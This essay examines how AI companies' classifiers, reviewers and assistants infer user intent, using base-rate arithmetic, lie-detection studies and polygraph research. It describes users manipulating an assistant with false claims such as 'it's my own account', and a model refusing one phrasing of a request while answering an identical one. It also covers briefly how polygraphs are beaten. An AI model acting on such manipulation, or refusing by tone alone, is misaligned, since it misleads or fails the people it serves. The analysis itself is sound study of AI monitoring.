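# Limits on inferring manipulation or malicious intent from what a user writes

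## What it means to judge intent from a conversation

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT try to identify users who mean harm. They use software that scores messages, staff who read some of the conversations that score badly, and the assistant itself, which can answer or decline a request. All three rely mostly on what the user typed. Malicious intent is a user's aim of causing harm with what the assistant provides, and the typed words are at best evidence of that aim.

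The question "How do I get into an online account without the password?" could come from a man who has lost the password to his old email, a security tester whose client has hired her to attack its login page, or a thief who has only somebody else's email address. A system that sees only those words has to treat all three people alike. Researchers call a request like this dual-use, because it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, explains the term with almost the same case, in which a user asks for code to get back into his own account and the code could also be used to break into other people's.

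Real conversations usually contain more than one line, so the tester may mention her contract, and the owner may complain that the recovery email never arrived. But the thief can write the same things, and he has more reason than the others to think about what will work.

### Four things a system may be judging

"Detecting harmful intent" can refer to at least four different judgements, and they need different evidence.

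A system may be judging whether the text contains a dangerous request. The account question is a request for a way past a login, and anyone with the company's policy can check the request against it. People will disagree about what the policy should prohibit and about borderline wordings, but they can debate both without knowing anything about the sender.

Judging intent from a conversation may mean judging whether a statement is false. Suppose a user says of an email account, "it's my own account". The email provider has the evidence that would settle this, but the chat doesn't include it. A contradiction within the conversation ("my account" in one message, "her account" in the next) is a reason for doubt, though the user may have misspoken or may be helping their mother with her account.

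Judging intent from a conversation may mean judging whether the user is manipulating the assistant, which is using false claims or framing to get it to do something it would decline to do if it knew the facts. This requires knowing both what is true and what the assistant would have done had it known. For example, writing "it's my own account" is manipulation when a thief does it but not when the owner does.

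Judging intent may also mean predicting what the user will do with the answer. This judgement matters most for preventing harm, but the text supports it least because the act has not happened yet. The thief may lose his nerve, and the owner, who meant no harm when he asked, may try the method on his ex-wife's account next month.

A reader can determine from the text only how dangerous the request is. Whether the user is lying, manipulating the assistant or intending harm depends on facts about the world or the person, and in ordinary cases one can be present without another. A patient who claims to be a nurse, hoping for a franker answer about her own tablets, has lied and manipulated the assistant, but she means no harm. Even a perfect lie detector would flag her but not a thief who asks his question bluntly.

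Some rules depend only on content. Constantin reported one in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026): OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". More often, judgements about content and intent are combined. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a language model acting as a judge sees a single query and nothing else. Its instructions ask how far the query requests dangerous information, then ask for a score for the user's intent, with 0 for "definitely benign", 0.5 for unclear and 1 for "definitely malicious". The judge therefore has to infer the person's intent from the content of the query. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a classifier considers what the user is literally asking for and whether there is "a hidden harmful intent", then labels the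 request harmful or safe. The researchers check the classifier's account of the user's goal by comparing it with one written by a human annotator. A good match shows that the classifier and the annotator read the prompt the same way, but it doesn't show that either was right about the user's goal, because nobody asked the user.

Yuan and colleagues sorted about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use into benign, dual-use and malicious, based on the prompt alone. They acknowledge that intent is "relatively subjective". Their example is "exploit this buffer overflow", a request to attack a common kind of software flaw that both students and criminals might type. They also say their classifier tended to label arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

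The same paper shows how much a model's response can depend on phrasing. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, two versions of a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the version that read like a terse engineering exercise but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light". Yuan and colleagues note that both ask for exactly the same information, and argue for training models on the safety of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the question. This single pair illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs. Yuan and colleagues also label the second version "malicious", although neither version gives a purpose and the difference between them is tone.

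*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tries to test whether a model responds to purpose rather than tone. It uses matched sets of prompts that keep the underlying task and level of detail fixed and vary only the intent, with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. This improves on comparing unrelated prompts, since the malicious prompts in the usual collections may simply be more technical. But a model can pick up the purpose in these prompts because the researchers wrote it in, and a sensible malicious user would send the benign version. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) comes closer to the problem of judging an account by holding the query constant and attaching a benign or a malicious scenario to it. Someone asking how to make fire without matches, for instance, may be a camper practising survival skills. However, the intent appears only in the scenario, which the company never sees in real use.

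### From message to action

Most monitoring systems follow roughly the same steps. A misuse classifier, which is a model, scores a message or conversation for likely policy violation or harm. If the score is above a threshold the company has chosen, the system flags the message or conversation, then blocks the reply, sends the conversation to a human reviewer, or acts in some other way. The reviewer may dismiss the flag or escalate it, perhaps to a warning or a ban.

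OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes such a process. In the automated stage, OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with digital fingerprints of known material) to examine both what users write and how they behave. OpenAI notes that a single message can seem harmless while a pattern across a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse.

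Trained staff then assess the flagged activity in context, looking at the exchange itself, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns of behaviour over time. OpenAI says it does this because automated systems may identify signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Human review only partly solves this problem. Reviewers can apply judgement, and they see more text and history than a classifier that scored one message, but nothing in the post suggests that they usually have independent knowledge of who the user is or what he plans.

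The reviewers also decide whether the activity violates OpenAI's policies and whether it indicates that the user may carry out an act of violence. The first decision is mostly a matter of comparing text with rules, while the second requires a prediction. Reviewers can then dismiss the case, give it low priority or send it for more detailed review. For an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once and may also close the person's other accounts. Users can appeal. A smaller set of cases goes to an in-depth investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It did so more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

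It is less clear how many flags a person reviews. The April post says trained staff assess an account or conversation whenever the system flags it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated a week later, says only that the team "may review flagged content". OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says the typical outcome is a warning or a blocked reply, with bans only "in a very limited set of circumstances", and a blocked reply presumably doesn't wait for a reviewer. The changes OpenAI announced in October will also let ChatGPT end a chat automatically when the chat shows signs that someone is fixating on violence. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to review. Many users are therefore probably judged by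 the classifier's score alone.

OpenAI's April post gives no thresholds and no error rates, so an outsider cannot tell from it how often a flag is right.

### How often is a flag right?

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about getting into an online account, each in their own words, and ten of them are thieves. A classifier flags 90% of the thieves and 10% of everyone else. Its developer could truthfully call it 90% accurate, since it sorts 900 of the 1,000 people correctly.

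| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Of the 108 people the classifier flags, nine are thieves and 99 are innocent. A false attribution means treating someone as deceptive, manipulative or malicious when they are not, so the company makes 99 of them if it treats everyone flagged as malicious. A program that never flagged anybody would be right about 990 of 1,000 people, which is 99% accuracy.

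It helps to have separate names for the quantities that "accuracy" blurs together:

- The **detection rate** is the share of truly malicious cases that the system flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 99 of 990, or 10%.
- The **base rate** is the share of malicious cases in the population under judgement, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
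- The **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that are truly malicious, here 9 of 108, or about 8%.

Researchers use the same four measures for lies, with "deceptive" in place of "malicious". The positive predictive value is the one that matters to a reviewer with a flagged conversation in front of her, and it follows from the other three. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

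positive predictive value = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If 500 of the 1,000 people are thieves instead, the same classifier flags 450 thieves and 50 innocent people, so nine in ten flags are right. Flags are right more often than before only because more of the people are thieves.

The **likelihood ratio** measures how far a flag should shift belief, whatever the share of thieves in the crowd. It is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. In the first crowd, the odds that a given person is a thief are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99, before the flag and 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, after it. Despite this large shift, the person is still probably innocent. In the second crowd, the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 9 to 1.

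All these figures assume a particular threshold. If the company raises it, the system flags fewer thieves and fewer innocent people. A stricter setting might catch six of the ten thieves and flag about ten of the 990 others, so six of about sixteen flags would be right and four thieves would go unnoticed. Whether that setting is better can't be determined from statistics, because it depends on how much harm a missed thief does and what happens to the people the system wrongly flags.

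Researchers often compare classifiers without fixing a threshold by reporting the **AUC**, or "area under the curve". This is the chance that a random guilty case scores higher than a random innocent one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The first crowd has 9,900 possible pairs of a thief and an innocent person, and with an AUC of 0.9 the thief scores higher in about 8,910 of them. Because the AUC is an average over all such pairs, it doesn't depend on the base rate, and it doesn't measure how many of the flags at a given threshold are correct. Two classifiers with the same AUC can also have quite different false-alarm rates at the strict thresholds a company would want to use.

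All of these measures require ground truth, which is independent knowledge of what a person intended or whether a statement was false. The table above has it only because the example is made up. A company can count its flags, but to fill in the two rows it has to know who was malicious, including among the people it never flagged. Its reviewers' opinions are a weak substitute because the reviewers were reading the same conversations.

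Research on lie detection is relevant because lie detection is the longest-studied attempt to infer a hidden mental state from what people say. Experimenters can tell some participants to lie and others to be truthful, so they know the right answers and can count the mistakes. The findings carry over only in part, because a false statement about the past differs from a plan to do harm.

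## How much lying shows, and how well people detect it

In a typical study of lying, volunteers, most of them university students, make true or false statements about their opinions or about events they have seen. Coders compare the liars with the truth-tellers on things like pauses, gaze and number of details. Other volunteers then watch, hear or read the statements and guess which are lies. The size of the differences between lies and truths limits how accurately they can guess.

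### How much liars differ from truth-tellers

The psychologist Bella DePaulo and her colleagues pooled 120 such studies in *Cues to Deception* (2003). They examined 158 possible cues, meaning anything observable that might differ between a true and a false statement. Most of the cues had no reliable link with lying, and most of the others had a weak one. On the typical cue, liars and truth-tellers differed by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

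The standardised difference, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily vary. Adult men and women differ in height by a *d* of nearly 2, so a stranger's height is good evidence of sex. A *d* of 0.1 is almost no evidence of which group someone belongs to. If a cue with a *d* of 0.1 follows the usual bell-shaped curve among both liars and truth-tellers, the two curves share 96% of their area. If half the people in a crowd were lying, an observer using the best possible cut-off would classify 52% of the crowd correctly.

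| Difference (*d*) | Overlap of the two curves | AUC | Best accuracy when half the statements are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the typical cue) | 96% | 0.53 | 52% |
| 0.4 (number of details) | 84% | 0.61 | 58% |
| 0.93 (a formula using many cues) | 64% | 0.74 | 68% |

In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) converted DePaulo's data into correlations and found that liars gave fewer details than truth-tellers (*r* = −.20, or a *d* of about 0.4). This is one of the better cues, and it also applies to writing. Eye contact had a correlation of .00 with lying, across 32 samples and 1,491 people. Yet when researchers asked people in 58 countries how to spot a liar, averted eyes were the most common answer in 51.

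Even the modest correlations may be too high. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke (2019) used Monte Carlo simulations to generate large numbers of imaginary studies and compared the results with the published research on cues. He argues that publication bias, small studies and small numbers of studies per cue may have greatly inflated many of the estimates. For example, in a study of 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers, the observed *d* must be at least 0.64 to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. If a cue's true *d* is 0.1 and journals print only significant results from studies of this size, every published estimate in the expected direction will be more than six times the true value.

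Cues that look strong but have had little testing are the riskiest to rely on. In Hartwig and Bond's table, seeming uncooperative has one of the stronger correlations with lying, at .32, but that figure comes from only three samples.

### How often people are right

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 published and unpublished documents, covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 41 people judged whether 16 statements by 16 strangers were lies or truths. Each statement lasted just under a minute. The judges had no special training or equipment and could not check the statements, though outside the laboratory people mostly discover lies later, through physical evidence or a third party.

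On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but the extremes came from studies with few judgments, and averages varied less in studies with more judgments. Bond and DePaulo therefore think chance best explains the occasional high score.

The judges correctly identified 61.3% of true statements and 47.6% of lies (the detection rate). They called the other 38.7% of true statements lies (the false-alarm rate). Dividing the detection rate by the false-alarm rate gives a "liar" verdict a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

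A ratio of 1.2 hardly changes a belief. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a statement is false should move to 55% on hearing that an ordinary judge has called it a lie. This is consistent with Bond and DePaulo's data, in which 55.8% of "lie" verdicts were correct in the samples where half the statements were lies. A prior belief of 10% should rise to 12%, and one of 1% to about 1.2%. Raising that 1% to roughly 50% would take 22 "lie" verdicts in a row if the judges erred independently. Their errors wouldn't be independent, because they would all be reacting to the same speaker.

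Bond and DePaulo argue that people have some ability to detect lies. Judges' verdicts on lies and on truths differ by about 0.4 standard deviations, measured against how much judges differ from one another. That gap is larger than most effects in social psychology and is good evidence that the ability exists. For someone judging a single statement, a more useful measure is the difference in how honest lies and truths appear. Bond and DePaulo put this at 0.24 standard deviations, which allows at most 55% accuracy when half the statements are lies.

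A reviewer of chat logs can't see or hear the writer, but this seems to reduce accuracy less than one might expect. In ten experimental comparisons, judges with written transcripts did better than judges with silent video. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound. Readers may be more suspicious, though, since judges in five comparisons rated transcripts as less truthful than video with sound.

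In 15 studies that varied speakers' time to prepare, judges were a little worse at telling lies from truths when the speakers had planned what to say. Someone typing to an assistant can usually spend as long as they like on a sentence.

### Truth bias and the share of lies

In most of these experiments half the statements were lies, but the judges called about 57% of them true. This tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants is called truth bias. Bond and DePaulo suspect that their figure understates the bias, because experiments make people consider whether a statement is a lie, which they mostly don't do in daily life. They also attribute some of the "true" judgments to the speakers, who try to seem truthful and partly succeed.

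Because judges do better with truths than with lies, a pattern that researchers call the veracity effect, their overall score depends on how many lies the experimenter includes. The communication researchers Park and Levine turned this into a simple model in 2001:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies).

By Bond and DePaulo's averages, a judge with the same skill throughout would score 61% on truths alone, 54% on an even mix, and 48% on lies alone. The 54% figure therefore depends partly on experimenters' habit of using equal numbers of lies and truths, and it would be misleading in a setting where lies are rare or common.

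If ten of 1,000 statements were lies, a judge with the average rates would correctly label about five of them as lies, but would also label 383 of the 990 truths as lies. The judge would be right 61% of the time and make nearly 80 false accusations for every correct one.

The model assumes that judges are equally suspicious everywhere, which Bond and DePaulo doubt. People have some idea of where others tend to lie, and liars can choose when to lie. If judges accuse less often where lying is rare, they will make fewer than 383 false accusations but miss more of the ten lies. Levine's *truth-default theory* starts from the claim that people assume honesty unless something prompts them to doubt it. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) applies that theory in a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, and covers the truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences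 of using equal numbers of lies and truths.

On this view, believing people by default is sensible wherever most of them are honest, and it looks like a defect only in an experiment where half of them are lying. It does mean that the occasional liar is believed too.

### Weak cues or wrong cues

When Hartwig and Bond began their 2011 analysis, researchers had two explanations for why people detect lies poorly. People might be relying on the wrong cues, such as averted eyes, and could learn to use better ones. Alternatively, the cues might be too weak for anyone to do well with them.

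To separate these, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which treats a judgement as something people make through a set of imperfect cues. The method has three steps:

1. Predict from the cues who is really lying. The predictions correlated .36 with the truth.
2. Predict from cues whom the judges will call a liar. These predictions correlated .63 with the judges' verdicts.
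3. Compare the two sets of predictions, to see whether the judges use the cues in the way that would best reveal lying. This correlation was .93.

Multiplying the three numbers gives the correlation between the judges' verdicts and the truth:

.36 × .63 × .93 = .21.

The cues to lying were weak, with a correlation of only .36 with whether someone was lying. If the judges had weighted the cues perfectly, raising the .93 to 1, their accuracy would have risen only from .21 to .23. In 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, cues predicted the right answer with an average correlation of .80. If the lie judges had cues that good and nothing else changed, their accuracy would reach .47.

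However, Hartwig and Bond inferred the .93. They had no studies that measured it directly, so they calculated it from the other numbers, which came from different groups of studies. They also assumed that the part of lying the cues don't explain is unrelated to the part of the verdicts they don't explain. If the two are as weakly related as they are in other fields, the match falls to between .73 and .86. Their conclusion still holds, because even at .73, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to about .27.

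Judges mostly go wrong in estimating how strongly a cue indicates lying. Hartwig and Bond compared the cues that correlate with lying to those that correlate with being judged a liar. A few of the correlations they report are below.

| Cue | Correlation with a "liar" verdict | Correlation with lying |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker seems competent | −.59 | −.02 |
| Statement is plausible | −.47 | −.11 |
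| Statement has many details | −.37 | −.20 |
| Speaker seems nervous | .30 | .12 |
| Speaker makes eye contact | −.15 | .00 |

Across 57 cues, the average link with judges' verdicts was nearly three times as strong as the average link with lying. Judges are right that lies tend to be less plausible and less detailed, but they rely on these signs much more than they should, so people whose true stories are odd or badly told risk being judged liars. The finding on competence is even more worrying. People who seemed incompetent were the most likely to be judged liars, but they lied no more than anyone else in the small amount of data available (three samples, 90 people).

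Eye contact also affects people's judgments about who is lying less than they claim. In surveys about how they spot liars, people name it first, but most of the other cues in the table of 66 predict their judgments better. Warning reviewers against the myth that liars avoid eye contact would therefore correct their stated beliefs about lying more than their judgments.

In some settings, judges do seem to follow the wrong cues. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh coded more than 1,100 utterances from a game in which players could lie whenever they liked, looking for 19 possible signs of lying. Listeners reacted to the familiar signs within a few hundred milliseconds, but speakers were more likely to produce those signs when telling the truth. One plausible reason is that liars know which signs people associate with lying and suppress them. If so, better-known cues would be less useful,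 and hesitations are at least as easy to remove from a typed message as from speech.

### Whether formulas do better

A human judge may not use all the information in a set of weak cues, but a statistical formula can weigh them all at once. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) collected 144 samples in which researchers had tried this, covering 26,866 statements. The combined cues correlated .52 with lying. In the samples that reported a best single cue, that cue correlated about .43 with lying, so most of the benefit came from one good cue. Studies that used more cues did no better than studies that used fewer.

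The .52 overstates how well the formulas detect lies. In each study, the researchers fitted their formula knowing who had lied, so it partly reflected accidents of that particular sample. Hartwig and Bond corrected for this with a standard statistical adjustment and got .42, which corresponds to a *d* of 0.93 and about 68% accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths.

This is clearly better than human judges' 54%. A formula that correctly classified 68% of lies and 68% of truths would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, compared with 1.2 for a human judge. It would still misclassify 32% of honest people as liars, and a result of "lying" would raise a 1% prior probability that someone is lying to only about 2%.

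The 68% is an estimate of how well the formulas would do on new statements of the same sort, not an observed result. We can't infer from it how well a formula developed on students describing a film would work on insurance claims. Hartwig and Bond point out that this approach needs many lies and truths told in similar situations, with the truth about each of them known. A company reviewing chats usually has neither a large set of comparable statements nor knowledge of which ones are true.

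Leanne ten Brinke, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, studied public appeals over missing relatives, including some made by people who had killed the relative. Raised eyebrows, smiles, fewer words and tentative language such as "maybe", taken together, separated the honest from the deceptive with 90% accuracy. But when ten Brinke later tested these findings on new cases, they failed to identify deceptive appeals, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

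A failure like that is unsurprising given Luke's argument about small samples and large effects. This is only one formula, and others may work better on new cases, but a formula's score on the cases used to develop it should count for little until someone has tested it on others.

In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) suggest that people struggle to detect lies because they try to combine too many supposed signs. In a series of experiments, they told some judges to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was, which was the best available cue. Those judges could tell lies from truths, while judges who followed their intuition performed at chance.

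This fits the 2014 finding that the strongest cue accounts for most of the accuracy in detecting lies, and it is a fair objection to the claim that people cannot detect lies at all. But liars can easily learn this kind of rule too. If they know that a reader is counting details, they can add some, and with a language model they can add as many as they want.

### Experience, training and suspicion

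Police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and customs officials have not been shown to detect lies better than non-experts such as students, even though they hear more of them. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which experts and non-experts judged the same statements. Non-experts did better by 0.025 standard deviations, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero. Across all the studies, including those that tested only one group, experts were right just under 55% of the time.

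Across all the studies, experts accused people of lying more often than non-experts did, judging 52% of statements true compared with 56%. In direct comparisons, the gap was smaller and could have been chance. People in most professions that deal with liars get poor feedback on their judgments. An officer who wrongly believes or disbelieves a suspect may never learn of the mistake.

DePaulo, Charlton and their colleagues (1997) pooled studies that had asked people to judge whether someone was lying and how sure they were, and found a correlation of .04 between confidence and accuracy. If two reviewers disagree about a conversation, one reviewer's certainty is therefore no reason to prefer her verdict.

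Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which judges had received training, so their 54% figure doesn't reflect the effect of training. Meissner and Kassin examined that effect in *"He's Guilty!"* (2002) using signal detection theory, which separately measures how well judges tell lies from truths and how readily they say "lie". They found that training and police experience made people more likely to say "lie" but no better at telling the difference, a pattern they called investigator bias.

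A percentage correct can hide such a bias. Bond and DePaulo's average judge catches 48% of lies and wrongly accuses 39% of truth-tellers. Suppose a training course makes this judge more suspicious but no more perceptive, so that she accuses 60% of truth-tellers. She will also catch about 68% of lies, an improvement her trainers can point to, and her accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths will still be 54%. But in a group where nearly everyone is honest, her accuracy will fall from about 60% to about 40%.

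The studies that Bond and DePaulo collected show the same trade-off. In studies where judges caught more lies, they tended to recognise fewer truths (a correlation of −.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differ mainly in how suspicious the judges were.

A questioner's suspicion can also change how guilty a suspect sounds. Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) had 52 volunteers question 52 others about a mock theft that some had committed and some had not. The researchers led some questioners to expect that most suspects were guilty, and others to expect that most were innocent. Those who expected guilt asked questions that presumed it, and they pressed hardest for a confession when the suspect was innocent. Other volunteers, who didn't know about these expectations, listened to recordings. They thought the suspects who had faced a suspicious questioner sounded more defensive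 and somewhat more guilty.

A reviewer who sees only conversations that a classifier has flagged has a similar reason to expect guilt. The parallel isn't exact, because she reads a finished conversation and can't provoke the user into sounding defensive. But the flag can still affect how she interprets an ambiguous sentence. If it does, her agreement with the classifier is weaker evidence that the classifier is right than if she hadn't known about the flag.

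### Whether the lies were too trivial

Most people who lie in laboratory studies, for example about whether they liked a film, have much less to lose than a murderer lying to a detective. Critics have argued that fear and guilt show when the stakes are high, so serious lies are easier to catch than the research suggests. O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues (2009) called the finding of near-chance accuracy a "mistaken conclusion".

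In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when the speakers were motivated, by 0.17 standard deviations. But comparisons between studies don't show this advantage. Accuracy was about 53% in studies with unmotivated speakers and 54% in studies with motivated ones. According to Bond and DePaulo, research on murderers' lies and other serious cases has also found accuracy within a few points of 50%.

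Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest people seemed. Judges called 57% of statements true when the speakers had no special reason to want to be believed, and 53% when they had one. On silent video, the rate fell from 54% to 47%. Bond and DePaulo attribute this to a shared stereotype of the liar as tormented and anxious. A person afraid of being disbelieved looks anxious whether or not he is lying, so the stereotype also leads judges to doubt honest people. The effect seems to be mostly visual, because motivation made no difference to how truthful people sounded.

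Hartwig and Bond tested the objection again in their 2014 analysis, which measured how well formulas, rather than human judges, could separate liars from truth-tellers. In 16 of their samples the speakers were highly motivated, most of them lying to cover up a crime, typically in a real criminal investigation. The cues correlated .55 with lying in those samples and .54 in samples where speakers had no special motivation. Lies that came with strong emotion were no easier to detect than others.

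They suggest that high stakes affect both liars and people telling the truth. An innocent murder suspect wants the detective to believe him at least as much as a guilty one does, and both will be tense. If tension rises equally in both, it can't help anyone tell them apart.

Sixteen samples are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the 2014 analysis can't exclude that serious and trivial lies come with different cues, even if they are equally detectable overall. Hartwig and Bond also grouped all interviews together. Newer questioning methods, designed to make liars and truth-tellers respond differently, may work better than passive observation. The evidence still undermines the claim that serious lies are easy to spot.

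The most relevant result for chat logs, which contain only words, may be from DePaulo, Lanier and Davis (1983), who varied both the speakers' motivation and what the judges could observe. Judges with access to nonverbal behaviour caught motivated liars more easily than unmotivated ones, but judges who had only the words caught the motivated liars less easily.

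## The polygraph: what a standardised test achieved

People who judge lies by watching, listening or reading do little better than chance. A polygraph examiner has the advantage of choosing the questions and recording how the person's body reacts. The polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin while the person answers yes-or-no questions.

Police use the polygraph to investigate crimes, and some government agencies use it to screen employees who are not suspected of anything. The fullest independent assessment of both uses is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written by a committee of scientists advising the US government.

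### How the comparison-question test works

The comparison-question test is the most widely used polygraph test in the world, according to Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*. If the police suspect a man of burglary, the test goes roughly like this:

1. The examiner interviews him, usually for between half an hour and two hours. She goes over the questions and tries to convince him that the instrument will catch any lie. For example, she may have him pick a number between three and seven, deny having picked each one in turn, and then show him that she can tell which denial was false. Some examiners cheat in this demonstration.
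2. She attaches the sensors and asks a series of questions. The relevant questions are about the burglary. The comparison questions are about wrongdoing in general, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" She has led him to answer no to these, although for most people that is a lie.
3. She compares his reactions to the two kinds of question. In a common scoring system, she rates the difference on a seven-point scale for each relevant question and each bodily measure.
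4. She adds up the ratings. Cut-offs chosen in advance determine whether the result is deceptive, truthful or inconclusive.

In another version, the examiner tells the suspect to lie in answer to the comparison questions, for example by denying that he ever lied before he turned 20. This makes the test easier to standardise, because the examiner doesn't have to manoeuvre each person into a lie.

Polygraph examiners infer lying from an assumption about what worries people; they don't claim that the instrument measures lying. An innocent man can deny the burglary calmly but will feel uneasy denying that he has ever stolen anything, so he should react more to comparison questions like that one. The burglar should react more to questions about the burglary because he has more to fear from them.

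The comparison makes the test better than looking for signs of nerves, because someone who is anxious throughout will react to both kinds of question, and much of that anxiety should cancel out.

### Why an innocent person can fail

Comparing a person's reactions to different questions doesn't remove the effect of fearing one particular accusation. An innocent man may know that the police think he is the burglar and that he could lose his job if he fails the test. He then has good reason to react more strongly to a question about the burglary than to one about petty theft. If he does, his chart will look like a guilty man's. The National Research Council concluded that no response the polygraph measures is unique to deception, and that this limits the gains from better equipment or scoring.

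The committee cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars if others already believe they are guilty, or if they belong to a stigmatised group. There is little research on whether this happens in polygraph tests. In one set of 1,141 training examinations, innocent African Americans failed significantly more often than innocent white people, but no research report on those data is available. The Council also describes a study of 375 tests that found no reliable difference in accuracy by race.

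A guilty person can also try to pass by deliberately changing what the polygraph records, all of which can be altered by physical or mental means. A burglar who understands the scoring, for example, could try to react more strongly to the comparison questions. Such countermeasures have worked in some laboratory studies, and the committee could not establish whether trained examiners would notice them.

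The concealed-information test avoids some of these problems by looking for recognition instead of lying. Suppose a burglar got in through a bathroom window and the police have kept this secret. The examiner asks the suspect whether the burglar came in by the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. Someone who was there should react most to the bathroom window, while all five should mean the same to an innocent person. If an innocent suspect's strongest reaction falls at random, it has a 1 in 5 chance of falling on the right answer, and a 1 in 625 chance of doing so on four such questions in a row.

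This is a sounder basis for an inference, but recognising a detail doesn't prove guilt, since the suspect may have heard it from a neighbour. Police also need several details that only they and the culprit know. Honts and colleagues estimate that even in Japan, the only country where police use the test widely, they use it in about 0.6% of criminal cases. An agency looking for unknown spies can't use it, because it has no particular incident to ask about.

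### What the studies found

The committee found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy and accepted 57. To be accepted, a study had to meet basic standards, such as establishing the truth independently of the test and using scorers who didn't know who was guilty. Even the accepted studies were mostly weak. On a five-point scale, only 18% scored in the top two grades for sound design, and only 9% for relevance to real use.

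The Council measured accuracy with an index equal to the AUC. Across 52 laboratory datasets covering 3,099 examinations, the median was 0.86, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. If the scores follow bell-shaped curves, an index of 0.86 allows about 78% accuracy when half the people are lying. That is higher than the 54% that human judges average and the roughly 68% estimated for formulas that combine behavioural cues.

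The concealed-information tests had a median of 0.88 and the comparison-question tests 0.85, a difference that could be due to chance. Only seven studies of real criminal cases were good enough to include, and their median was 0.89.

The committee thought that both the laboratory and the field figures were probably too high. Most laboratory subjects were students, military trainees or other volunteers. The guilty ones had typically just committed a staged crime, so it was clear what counted as a lie, and failing the test had few consequences. The committee still concluded that when the test is about a specific incident and the people taking it have not learned countermeasures, it can separate lying from truth-telling "well above chance, though well below perfection".

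It would not extend that conclusion to screening. A screening examiner has no particular crime to ask about, so she has to ask something like "Have you ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person?" An employee who once mentioned a project to his wife may not know whether the truthful answer is yes. The relevant questions also become as general as the comparison questions, which probably reduces the difference between liars' and truth-tellers' reactions.

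The committee found only one study of real screening, covering 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Its index was 0.81, but the study didn't meet the committee's minimum standards. A Defense Department study that imitated screening did meet them and reported 0.90. However, when its examiners failed an innocent person, they could look for an explanation other than lying and remove that person from the study if they found one. They didn't look for one when they had correctly failed a guilty person, so the test looked better than it was.

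### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The Council illustrated screening with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an index of 0.90, better than it expected of any real polygraph. The first three rows below are the committee's figures, and the rest follow from them.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
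| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail | 5 | 51 |
| Spies among those who pass | 2 of 8,394 | 8 of 9,959 |

At the sensitive setting, failing the test multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by five. But those odds start at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 200. The agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, and it would still miss two.

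At the strict setting, about 19 of every 20 people who fail are innocent and eight of the ten spies pass, even though the likelihood ratio of 51 would be impressive evidence in most contexts. The test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly at this setting, but an agency that passed everybody would classify 99.9% correctly.

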